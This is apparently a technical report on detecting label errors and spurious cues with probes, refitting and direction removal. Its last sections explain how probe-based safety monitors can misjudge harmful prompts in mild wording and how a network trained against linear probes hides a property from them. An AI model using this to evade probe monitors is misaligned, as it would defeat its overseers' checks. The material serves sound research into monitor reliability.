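A mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so a network that was not trained on it confidently classifies it as a cat in the early layers. A network trained on the wrong label can fit that label only in the last layers. The two results together are a better sign of a wrong label than late fitting alone, which also occurs with unclear and rare pictures. They still don't distinguish mislabelled pictures from correctly labelled ones that resemble another class.

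Choosing a suitable layer can prevent some false alarms. For the 100 pictures that were most ambiguous without their label, the networks' final output matched the given label 25% of the time, while a nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 matched it 98% of the time. A detector that flags every disagreement would have flagged 75 of these pictures using the output and two using layer 4. Because these pictures were chosen for being the most ambiguous, the difference over a whole dataset would be much smaller.

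### The order in which examples are learned

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. Graziani and colleagues' half-corrupted network followed this order, fitting its true labels sooner than its random ones. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, attributes the order to how training sums the adjustments from different examples. Correctly labelled images of cats, for example, produce similar adjustments that reinforce one another, while mislabelled examples produce conflicting ones that largely cancel out early in training.

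To use this signal, a researcher records the network's prediction for every training example after each pass through the data, and notes the pass after which the prediction no longer changes. Examples whose predictions settle late may be mislabelled, and their early predictions can suggest the correct label. When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR10, the network at first assigned the mislabelled pictures to their original classes.

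Prediction depth and learning time are correlated, since examples that settle early in training also tend to have low prediction depth. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence that an example is mislabelled than it would be if they were independent.

### How detectors compare

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared detectors that use a network's outputs during training. Each detector flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, and the researchers measured the share of wrong labels it missed. Each missed label therefore means one false alarm, so if a detector misses 30% of the wrong labels, 30% of its flags are false alarms.

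| Detector | CIFAR10, random errors (20%) | CIFAR10, paired errors (20%) | CIFAR10, human errors (9%) | Clothing1M, real errors (38%) | Food-101N, real errors (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, averaged over training | 7.2% | 6.1% | 23.4% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Margin, last pass only | 9.4% | 11.7% | 33.4% | 30.5% | 46.2% |
| Cross-validated networks | 9.3% | 33.1% | 29.5% | 33.1% | 44.5% |
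| First pass that predicts the given label | 19.2% | 22.0% | 47.1% | 44.9% | 42.8% |

(With paired errors, wrong labels from one class all go to one particular other class. Clothing1M and Food-101N are collections of clothing and food photographs.)

The first detector averages the network's class probabilities over all passes through the data and then takes the margin. It was the most reliable overall and needs only one training run. The average includes the early passes, when the network still assigns many mislabelled examples to their true classes. Detecting mislabelled examples by when they are first learned worked much worse, perhaps because this reduces the whole record to one number, which a single lucky prediction can change.

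The cross-validated detector is the closest to the probe procedure above. But Pickler and colleagues trained a whole network for each fold, so their results don't show how well a linear probe on a pretrained model would do.

Human errors were harder to find than artificial ones, even on the same pictures. The best detector missed 12.6% of the errors in human annotators' labels, 40% of which were wrong, compared with 5.7% when tested with 50% random errors. People tend to mislabel pictures that are also hard for a network to classify. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a similar gap for systems that locate objects in pictures. Earlier tests of error detectors had relied mainly on artificial errors, and the same detectors performed poorly on real ones. A detection rate measured on artificial errors is therefore likely to be higher than the rate on real ones.

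### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if wrong labels are rare. Let *η* be the share of labels that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong labels that the detector catches, and *f* the share of right labels that it flags. The share of flags that are correct, its precision, is

*cη* / (*cη* + *f*(1 − *η*))

A detector that catches 90% of wrong labels and flags 5% of right ones is less precise when fewer labels are wrong. If 10% of 10,000 labels are wrong, it flags 900 of the 1,000 wrong labels and 450 of the 9,000 right ones, so its precision is 67%. If only 1% are wrong, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong labels and 495 of the 9,900 right ones, and its precision drops to 15%. To get back to 67%, it would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of the right labels.

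A precision of 15% is acceptable if a person checks the flags, because they can find 90% of the errors by reading 585 examples instead of 10,000. If 1% of labels are wrong, changing every flagged label automatically would do harm. It would make 495 correct labels wrong and leave 10 errors in place, raising the number of wrong labels from 100 to at least 505. If 10% are wrong, the same rule could reduce the number from 1,000 to 550.

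### Relabelling and retraining

Ketha and Ramaswamy tried automatic relabelling on their networks trained with planted label errors. They fitted their subspace probe to each layer using the corrupted labels and chose the layer where it best predicted the true labels of a clean validation set. They then replaced every training label with that probe's prediction and trained the network for up to 30 more passes, using the validation set to decide when to stop. The validation set was a fifth of the test data, which for CIFAR10 is 2,000 pictures with trusted labels.

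The results depended on how many right labels the probe spoiled. With *p* = 0.2, about 18% to 20% of the labels were wrong at the start:

| Network and data | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Change in number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 93.7% | 1.2% | −88% |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 81.4% | 8.9% | −41% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR10 | 5.6% | 0.5% | −3% |
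| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 5.9% | 24.5% | +92% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the probe corrected about 8,800 labels and spoiled about 4,400, because there were over four times as many right labels to spoil.

Retraining improved accuracy on true labels for the three small convolutional networks and for the fully connected network on MNIST, sometimes substantially when corruption was high. The gain was marginal for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. At *p* = 0.2, accuracy fell for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet. The retrained networks were generally no more accurate than the probe that had supplied their labels.

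A probe can classify new pictures well and still correct few of the wrong labels in the training set. On MNIST at *p* = 0.8, the best probe on the fully connected network classified most test pictures correctly, but relabelling corrected less than 8% of the wrong training labels. The probe had been fitted to those same wrong labels, and the network had memorised them too. Cross-validation would avoid fitting the probe to the labels it is meant to correct, but the network would still have memorised them.

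The clean validation set can also be used for early stopping, which is simpler than relabelling. The MNIST network's early peak in accuracy was higher than the probe's accuracy after training, and 2,000 trusted labels are enough to detect that peak. Relabelling makes more sense when the network is already trained or when the goal is the cleaned dataset itself.

### Rare examples that look like mistakes

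Many false alarms are correctly labelled examples of something rare. If a dataset contains one photograph of an ostrich, a probe trained without it has seen no ostriches and may well give "bird" a low probability. The network will also learn the ostrich late, because few other examples produce the same weight updates. *Memorization in deep learning* describes this pattern for both atypical and mislabelled examples.

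Vitaly Feldman has argued that networks may need to memorise unusual examples, including some mislabelled ones, to generalise well. Real data often have a long tail of rare types with only one or two examples each. A learning algorithm can't tell whether a single unusual example is mislabelled or the only one of its type. Memorising a mislabelled example usually does little harm, because few new examples resemble it. But if the network fails to memorise a genuine rare example, it will misclassify new examples of that type, and with enough rare types these errors add up.

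Deleting every suspicious example removes rare, correctly labelled examples along with the mislabelled ones. Baldock and colleagues warn that this could bias a network against rare subgroups, and they consider the problem unsolved. Prediction depth helps somewhat to distinguish the two kinds of example, because when a picture is left out of training, its depth tends to be low if it is mislabelled and high if it is rare.

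Removing flagged examples can make a network rely more on a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, a detector that relies on the background would tend to flag the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, all of which are correctly labelled. Removing them would leave no waterbirds on land in the training set. The background would then predict the label even more reliably, and the network would be less likely to learn the shape of the bird.

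### Errors that follow a rule

The opposite mistake is to miss a wrong label because many other examples have the same error. If annotators label every wolf "dog", a cross-validated probe learns this from the other wolves and gives the wrong label a high probability. The network also learns the label early and at low depth. Since the error carries over to new wolves, the network has not memorised anything, and none of the signals above will flag the error.

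The paired errors in the comparison by Pickler and colleagues are a mild version of this. On CIFAR-10, the cross-validated detector missed 33% of paired errors and 9% of random ones. On CIFAR-100, it missed 63% of paired errors and 14% of random ones. Four-fifths of the examples in each class still had their true label, so the detectors could learn the correct rule from the majority. If annotators mislabel every example of a type, there is no correctly labelled majority to learn from, and relabelling would only spread the error. Ketha and Ramaswamy mention this risk when they recommend human oversight.

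Kantamneni and colleagues found what may be mislabelled examples in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature of a sparse autoencoder activated on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled "grammatical" did look ungrammatical. Logistic regression on the activations also turned up such sentences. The researchers then had three large language models judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for about 25% of them. Native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of labels in an earlier check, so some of these differences are probably the models' mistakes.

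The researchers also compared a single feature, a probe with 128 features and logistic regression, all trained on the original labels. Measured against the language models' verdicts, the three were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences where those verdicts contradicted the original labels, the single feature was the most accurate, the 128-feature probe came second and logistic regression was clearly last. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the single feature must have done worse on the remaining sentences, so it was not simply better at classifying grammar. But the result fits the idea that a more flexible probe can learn the annotators' habits along with the concept.

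Finding systematic errors requires labels from another source. A researcher can have experts relabel a random sample, including examples that no detector flagged, and look for a property that the disagreements share. If the mislabelled examples are mostly wolves, or mostly harmless prompts that contain the word "kill", that property is a cue, and the researcher can then test whether the network relies on it.

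A dataset can contain a spurious cue even if every label is right. In another dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, the task was to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text. A single feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The generated texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Logistic regression had also learned this difference, since its scores on unrelated text were highest at punctuation marks.

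## Telling whether a cue is present or used

An auditor who suspects that a bird classifier relies on the background can label some pictures by background and fit a probe to predict those labels from a layer's activations. If the probe does well, the layer encodes the background. Finding out whether the classifier's answers depend on the background requires a further test.

### One layer, two readouts

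Suppose two networks have the same last activation, which consists of two numbers, but different readouts. The first number is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The bird readout has weights (1, 0) and the background readout has weights (0.2, 0.9). Each readout computes the weighted sum of the two numbers and outputs "waterbird" if the sum is positive.

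| Picture | Activation | Bird readout | Background readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.1 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.7 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.7 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.1 |

The background readout is right when bird and background agree and wrong when they conflict. If softmax converts the scores to probabilities, swapping the background changes this readout's probability of "waterbird" by 42 percentage points but does not change the bird readout's probability.

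Probes give identical results for the two networks because the activations at the probed layer are identical. A probe for the bird scores 100% in both, and so does a probe for the background. Control tasks and better baselines can't tell them apart either, because the networks differ only in weights after that layer.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 68.8% on the worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. With group DRO, which minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error, it reached 90.6%. When the researchers replaced both readouts with new ones fitted to balanced data, the scores became 91.1% and 90%. The layers feeding the two readouts therefore contained about the same information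 about the birds, and most of the original 22-point gap came from how the readouts weighted it.

Networks also encode properties that their task doesn't need. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found this for linguistic properties.

A cue can become harder to detect with a linear classifier while the model's output still depends on it. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Gender is the cue, because 94% of the blond people in the dataset are women. In many of these models, a linear classifier predicted gender less accurately after training than before. Yet none of the 78 models correctly classified more than 51% of the images in the combination of hair colour and gender where it did worst.

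### Accuracy for each combination

The simplest way to test whether a classifier relies on a cue is to score it separately on each combination of concept and cue, as Sagawa and colleagues did with Waterbirds. If the classifier relies on the background, most of its wrong predictions will match the background.

A low score on the worst combination alone is not enough. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, and tested each network on pictures of birds with backgrounds and on pictures of the same kinds of birds against plain grey.

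| Training pictures | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned from those pictures that water goes with waterbirds. On pictures with backgrounds, it still did about as badly as the network trained with a 95% match. (Both had been pretrained on ImageNet, where they may have learned this association.) A score near 75% can therefore occur because the network learned to use the background as a cue, or because it never learned to ignore backgrounds.

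The grey-background column gives better evidence. All four networks recognised the birds almost equally well once the background was removed, including the one trained without any conflicting pictures. The background had evidently been overriding the bird features the networks had learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, much as in the two-number example.

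Some datasets have no examples of a particular combination of cue and label. Izmailov and colleagues used chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, which is a treatment for it. As far as they know, the dataset contains no healthy patients with a drain. An auditor can compare sick patients with and without drains, but can't check whether a drain alone would trigger a false alarm.

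Scores on rare combinations are also imprecise. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so a measured accuracy of 75% on them has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

### Comparing the cue's direction with the readout

If the readout is linear, an auditor can calculate how much the cue contributes to its score. Let *w* be the readout's weights, *m*₁ the average activation with the cue and *m*₀ the average without it, over examples that have the same concept. The average change in the score is then exactly

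*w* · (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

In the two-number example, switching from land to water changes the activation by (0, 2). This changes the score by 0 for the bird readout and by 1.8 for the background readout, which matches the table. With more than two classes, *w* is the difference between the weights of the two classes being compared.

Measuring the angle between the readout's weights and the cue probe's weights can give the wrong answer, because the probe's weights are fitted to predict the cue well, which includes cancelling noise. Suppose the activation is (*s* + *n*, *n*), where *s* is the cue and *n* is unrelated noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), which subtract the noise and leave *s*. A readout with weights (1, 1) is perpendicular to this probe, yet its score, *s* + 2*n*, depends on the cue. A readout with weights (0, 1) is at 45 degrees to the probe's line, yet its score, *n*, does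 not depend on the cue. The difference of averages, (2, 0), gives the right answer for both readouts.

Even the correct calculation has two limits. It only covers the last activations, because earlier layers have no single set of readout weights. It also counts every difference between the two sets of examples as part of the cue. If pictures with water are also brighter, *m*₁ − *m*₀ includes brightness.

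### Refitting only the last layer

If a classifier does badly on conflicting examples, the next thing to find out is whether its last layer contains the concept at all. Kirichenko and colleagues test this by keeping every layer except the readout:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out examples with labels for both concept and cue. Keep all examples of the rarest combination and an equal number of each other combination, chosen at random.
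3. Discard the readout and fit a new linear one to the last activations of these examples.
4. Repeat with ten random selections and average the weights.
5. Measure accuracy on each combination in a separate test set.

The cue doesn't predict the label in the balanced data, so using it doesn't make the new readout more accurate there. A balanced set from Waterbirds holds at most 532 pictures, while the last activation of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers. A readout could fit any labelling of so few pictures, by Cover's formula. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and choose its strength using half of the validation set.

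Tests of the method used two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and negation words are a cue for "contradiction". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the cue.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
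| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

(The averages weight each combination by how common it is in the training set.)

The last layer of the CelebA network already contained most of the information needed to recognise blond hair across both genders, but the old readout used it poorly. Average accuracy fell because the cue had helped on the many examples where it matched the concept. Changing only the readout did about as well as Group DRO, which needs cue labels for the whole training set and reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the worst groups.

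Izmailov and colleagues extended the comparison to six datasets. After refitting, no specialised training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on the worst group. Refitting barely changed the performance of the best group DRO networks on most datasets, which suggests that their readouts were already close to the best available. Some networks trained with specialised methods got worse on the rarest combinations late in training, and refitting restored their performance. Their readouts had come to rely more on the cue, although the concept could still be read from the layer below.

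A good score after refitting doesn't show that the network learned the concept from its training set. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a readout on a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds, and got 88.2% on the worst group. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. A larger pretrained network scored 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. Waterbirds is therefore a poor dataset for studying what a network learns in spite of a cue, although it is still useful for studying what a readout ignores. On the other datasets, training improved the refitted score of every model they tried.

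Refitting also corrects faults unrelated to the cue. In one of the six datasets, the satellite images used for refitting were more recent than those used for training. Refitting improved even the best group DRO networks on this dataset, and Izmailov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the difference in dates. An auditor can control for such effects by fitting another readout to the same number of held-out examples in which the cue still predicts the label. Only the difference between the two refitted readouts comes from breaking the link between cue and label.

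Refitting the last layer can't fix some of a network's reliance on a cue, because that reliance comes from earlier layers. When a picture has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on ImageNet pictures stripped of their usual texture. Training the entire network on such pictures raises it to 81.4%.

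### Removing the cue's direction

Refitting shows what a different readout could do. To find out what the existing one does, an auditor can delete the cue from the activations and see whether the output changes. For a cue with a single direction *v* of length 1, the edited activation is

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

In the two-number example, *v* is (0, 1) and the edit sets the second number to zero. The bird readout's scores stay the same. The background readout's scores become +0.2 for waterbirds and −0.2 for landbirds, so it now classifies all four pictures correctly.

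Removing most properties requires deleting more than one direction. Elazar and colleagues fit a linear classifier for the property, delete the directions it uses, and fit another to what remains. They repeat this until a new classifier's accuracy is within one point of that from always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT, a 2018 language model, just before the step that predicts words. The text was fully visible, so BERT only had to reproduce each word, and it got about 94% right before any directions were deleted.

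Deleting directions can do damage whatever they encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 56.5% | 12.3% |
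| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes easily read phrase boundaries from BERT's activations, but deleting them did not hurt its performance. Probes also easily read the 12-tag part of speech, and deleting that lowered BERT's score by 32 points, compared with about four for deleting random directions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the output was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses the property.

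The result also depends on whether the input word is hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word and had BERT predict it from context, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter a little when BERT has to infer a word, even if it doesn't need them to copy one.

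Some researchers add a direction to the activations instead of deleting it. If the output changes, the network can respond to that direction, but a large enough addition may change the output even if the network doesn't normally use the direction.

### What removal can get wrong

Deleting a cue may also remove other information. BERT's activations have only 768 components, so removing 738 directions for grammatical role left almost nothing, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving the deleted property back as an extra input and retraining the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered to between 92.7% and 97.3% for the other five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so the procedure had evidently deleted more than grammatical role.

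Removing a single badly chosen direction can also damage the concept while leaving the cue in place. Suppose an auditor finds the background's direction by subtracting the average activation for pictures with land from the average for pictures with water. If bird and background match in 95% of pictures and both kinds of bird are equally common, most pictures with water also show waterbirds, so the difference points along (0.9, 1) instead of (0, 1).

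Deleting that direction changes a waterbird on water from (1, 1) to about (0.06, −0.05), which removes nearly everything about the bird and lowers the bird readout's score from 1 to 0.06. A waterbird on land changes only from (1, −1) to (1.05, −0.94), and the background readout still misclassifies it as a landbird, with a score of −0.64. An auditor would see the bird readout get worse and the background readout make the same errors as before, which is the opposite of what a correct removal shows.

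To avoid removing the concept along with the cue, it is better to find the cue's direction on examples in which the two are independent. Even then, the probe can learn another feature that correlates with the cue instead of the cue itself. After removing the direction, it helps to check on balanced examples whether probes for the concept still work and whether probes for the cue now fail.

Changes in accuracy can also help distinguish reliance on a cue from general damage caused by removing it. If a classifier follows a misleading cue, removing that cue should improve accuracy on examples where it conflicts with the correct label, though it may lower accuracy where the two match. General damage tends to lower accuracy on both kinds of example. The test is therefore easier to interpret for spurious cues than for the properties Elazar and colleagues studied, where accuracy falls whether the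 classifier used the property or removal caused general damage.

### Finding cues that nobody listed

All these tests need a suspected cue. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, BEE, that instead searches for cues by comparing a readout's weights with the meanings of words. BEE uses models such as CLIP, which turns pictures and text into vectors in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog".

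1. Give each class in a linear readout the vector of its own name as its starting weights, then train the readout on the labelled pictures.
2. Have a captioning model describe the training pictures, and extract words and phrases from the captions.
3. Delete phrases that refer to any of the classes, using a language model, a dictionary of word relations or both.
4. For each class, rank the remaining phrases by how strongly its trained weights favour them, and keep those above the point where the ranked scores level off.

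The score of phrase *c* for class *k* is

*w*ₖ · *M*(*c*) − min over all classes *j* of *w*ⱼ · *M*(*c*)

where *M*(*c*) is the phrase's vector. This resembles the comparison between a cue's direction and the readout, with text supplying the direction. It needs no conflicting pictures, so it can find a cue that never fails in the available data.

On Waterbirds, BEE listed "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds and "lake", "boat" and "pond" for waterbirds. It also listed "swimming", which is arguably part of what defines a waterbird. For offensive comments in CivilComments, it returned "troll" and "hate", which are related to offensiveness. A person therefore has to decide which phrases are cues.

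On ImageNet, the method had 368,170 candidate phrases. Păduraru and colleagues tested three of its discoveries by generating 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 with the suspected cue added.

| Animal | Added to the picture | Right before | Right after | Given the class tied to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
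| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

None of the pictures contained the class in the last column. The peafowl result is strong evidence of reliance, because in nearly all the errors the classifier chose the class that BEE had predicted. With the Bernese mountain dog, about half of the pictures with shrimp and pasta received some third label, so the new objects probably affected the classifier's output in other ways too. Adding objects with no link to any class would have shown how large those other effects were.

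The size of the effect also depends on the pictures. In a smaller test with another image generator, accuracy on 20 pictures of peafowl with a firefighter fell to 50%, though every error was again "fire truck".

The firemen affected other networks trained on ImageNet very differently. AlexNet recognised 4.6% of the peafowl beside them, the basis for the paper's claim that a cue can cut accuracy by up to 95%. A ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% with its older published weights and 80.1% with newer ones, and several others recognised more than 98%. All these networks were trained on the same data, in which firemen and fire trucks occur together, so a cue's presence in a dataset doesn't show whether a given network uses it.

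The cues BEE found in medical text had a smaller effect. The method linked the phrase "chest examination" to notes that report no abnormality. Adding the phrase to every note lowered the classifier's recall on abnormal cases by 2.2 percentage points.

Păduraru and colleagues also removed all conflicting examples from three training sets and penalised readouts for favouring either class on the listed phrases. If BEE had found the right cues, this penalty should help more than the same penalty applied to random phrases.

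| Worst-group accuracy | No penalty | Random phrases | BEE's phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.2% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| CelebA | 9.6% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CivilComments | 18.6% | 19.1% | 31.3% |

BEE's phrases clearly helped on two of the three datasets, though the result on Waterbirds stayed far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by refitting on balanced pictures. Three tested cases are too few to estimate the share of false alarms on ImageNet. BEE can only find cues that a caption mentions, so it would miss a hospital's scanner noise or a faint watermark.

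*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for cues in a classifier's mistakes, without using words. If a network labels both a duck on a lake and a sparrow by a lake "waterbird", something their activations share may be responsible. For each predicted class, the method collects held-out examples that belong to the class and examples that the network wrongly assigns to it. It then searches for a small set of directions that is enough to produce the same prediction for both. Finally, it refits the readout to classify complete activations well but do badly when given only those directions.

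The method needs no labels for the cue. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 83.4%, while last-layer refitting balanced only by class reached 72.2%. This comparison puts refitting at a disadvantage, because Kirichenko and colleagues designed it to use cue labels. With those labels, it reached 88.3%. On the other four datasets with results by group, the method beat class-balanced refitting by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

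These scores measure how well the method repairs a classifier, so they are only indirect evidence that it finds cues. In an experiment on chest X-rays, Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, and worst-group accuracy was still higher than after refitting without directions. Six directions worked best, which matches the number of cues labelled in that dataset, but this could be a coincidence.

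The directions may also contain part of the concept, because the search doesn't exclude features that genuine waterbirds share. A waterbird mislabelled "landbird" would make this worse, because the network's correct answer would count as a mistake and the features shared with other waterbirds would be those of the bird itself. Auditors should remove label errors from the held-out set first, and treat whatever either method finds as a candidate for the tests above.

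### Properties that a linear probe can't find

A linear probe can also miss a property that the network uses. A small classifier in a 2026 interpretability puzzle detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it asks a question or mentions food, each with over 95% accuracy. Linear probes on the 64 activations of one hidden layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. A small nonlinear probe on the same activations reached 0.99 for that property.

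The layer encoded whether a text mentions a country by its distance from zero along one direction. Texts that mention a country lay close to zero, and the others lay far from it on either side. No linear probe can separate the two groups, because any flat boundary across this direction leaves texts without a country on both sides. The direction was close to the one that encodes food, with positive values for texts that mention food and negative values for texts that don't. Mentions of food and of countries were statistically independent, so the network was not using one to predict the other.

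A boundary that includes squares can find such a property. It has the form

*hᵀAh* + *w* · *h* + *b* = 0

where the matrix *A* holds a weight for every square and every product of two components. Fitted to the eight directions along which the activations varied most, this boundary reached an AUROC of 0.97. The squared position along the food direction reached 0.98 by itself. Simpler guesses worked less well. Assigning each text to the nearer of the two class averages was no better than chance, and the overall length of the activation gave an AUROC of 0.79.

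Later layers can easily use this encoding. Many networks apply a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If one unit receives *x* and another receives −*x*, their outputs add up to the distance of *x* from zero, which a linear readout can use directly.

The puzzle shows that a linear probe's failure to find a property is not evidence that the property is absent. It doesn't show how often networks encode properties in this way, because a puzzle is likely to feature an unusual case. A network can also learn such an encoding when it is trained against linear probes. When the puzzle's solver trained a similar classifier to defeat linear probes for countries, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.52, while a nonlinear probe still reached 0.97.

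If a linear probe fails, the auditor can try one that also includes the squares and pairwise products of the activation's components, but this adds many weights. An activation with 64 components has 2,080 squares and products, and one with 4,096 has about 8.4 million. The auditor therefore usually has to reduce the activation to a few directions first, which risks discarding the property. The new probe also needs its own control task because it can memorise more than the linear one.

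Removing directions would not expose this property either. Elazar and colleagues' procedure stops when no linear classifier beats guessing, so here it would stop before deleting anything. The output would stay the same, and an auditor might conclude that the network ignores countries. Replacing the country's name in the text and comparing the outputs avoids this mistake, because it doesn't depend on how the layer encodes the property.

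## Why probes themselves learn surface cues

The previous tests use probes to check whether a network relies on a cue. But a probe is also a trained classifier, so it can learn a cue even when the network relies on the concept. This is a serious fault in a probe monitor, because the probe's output is the safety verdict.

### A two-number example

Suppose an activation has one number for the cue and one for the concept. In the training data, harmful prompts average +1.5 on the cue and +0.5 on the concept, while harmless prompts average −1.5 and −0.5. The class averages therefore differ by 3 on the cue and 1 on the concept. Both numbers vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

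A mean-difference probe uses the difference between the class averages as its weights, here 3 for the cue and 1 for the concept. A typical harmful prompt scores 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5, and a typical harmless one scores −5. A harmful prompt in mild language, with cue −1.5 and concept +0.5, scores 3 × (−1.5) + 1 × 0.5 = −4. The cue outweighs the concept, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless, almost as confidently as it does a typical harmless one.

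If the classes differ by *a* along the cue and *b* along the concept, this conflicting prompt scores −(*a*² − *b*²)/2. Because of the squares, a cue that separates the classes three times as widely as the concept has nine times as much influence on the score.

More training data of the same kind would not help. If the noise is Gaussian, (3, 1) is already the best direction for classifying new prompts from the same source. The direction that logistic regression learns also depends on how noisy each feature is. If the cue were three times as noisy as the concept, the two would be equally informative, and a probe that adjusted for the noise would give the conflicting prompt a score of zero.

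### Contests between features of text

A 2026 experiment tested which of two features a classifier learns when both fit the labels perfectly. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that had learned to tell the languages apart would group Spanish prose with Spanish code, while one that had learned to recognise code would group it with English prose.

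The researchers used 37 features, including harmful advice, lying, formal style and capital letters, which gave 663 usable pairs. They tested each pair in both orientations (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), making 1,326 contests. In each contest, they trained a linear probe on passage-averaged activations from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model on the same task.

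They then gave each feature a single strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how much a classifier favours one feature over the other. Chess ratings predict results in the same way. To test the strengths, they fitted them on all pairs but one and predicted which feature the classifier would favour in the remaining pair.

| | Linear probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 96.5% of pairs | 92.4% of pairs |
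| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 99.7% of triplets | 98.4% of triplets |
| Average shift from exaggerating the losing feature | 0.22 nats | 3.7 nats |
| Effect of naming the intended feature in the prompt | Hardly any | Usually shifts towards it |

(A nat is a unit of log-odds. A shift of 5 nats multiplies the odds by about 150.)

For probes, a feature's strength closely tracked how far it moved the average activation, as the two-number example predicts. The strongest features included the passage's language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Both affect nearly every word, so averaging over the passage preserves them. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest.

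To test whether the safety features lost because the passages expressed them too mildly, the researchers exaggerated the losing feature, for instance by making every sentence of a passage a blatant lie. This changed the winner in only one of the 663 probe contests. Clear contests were typically decided by 5 to 20 nats. The ranking of features for probes was also nearly the same in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

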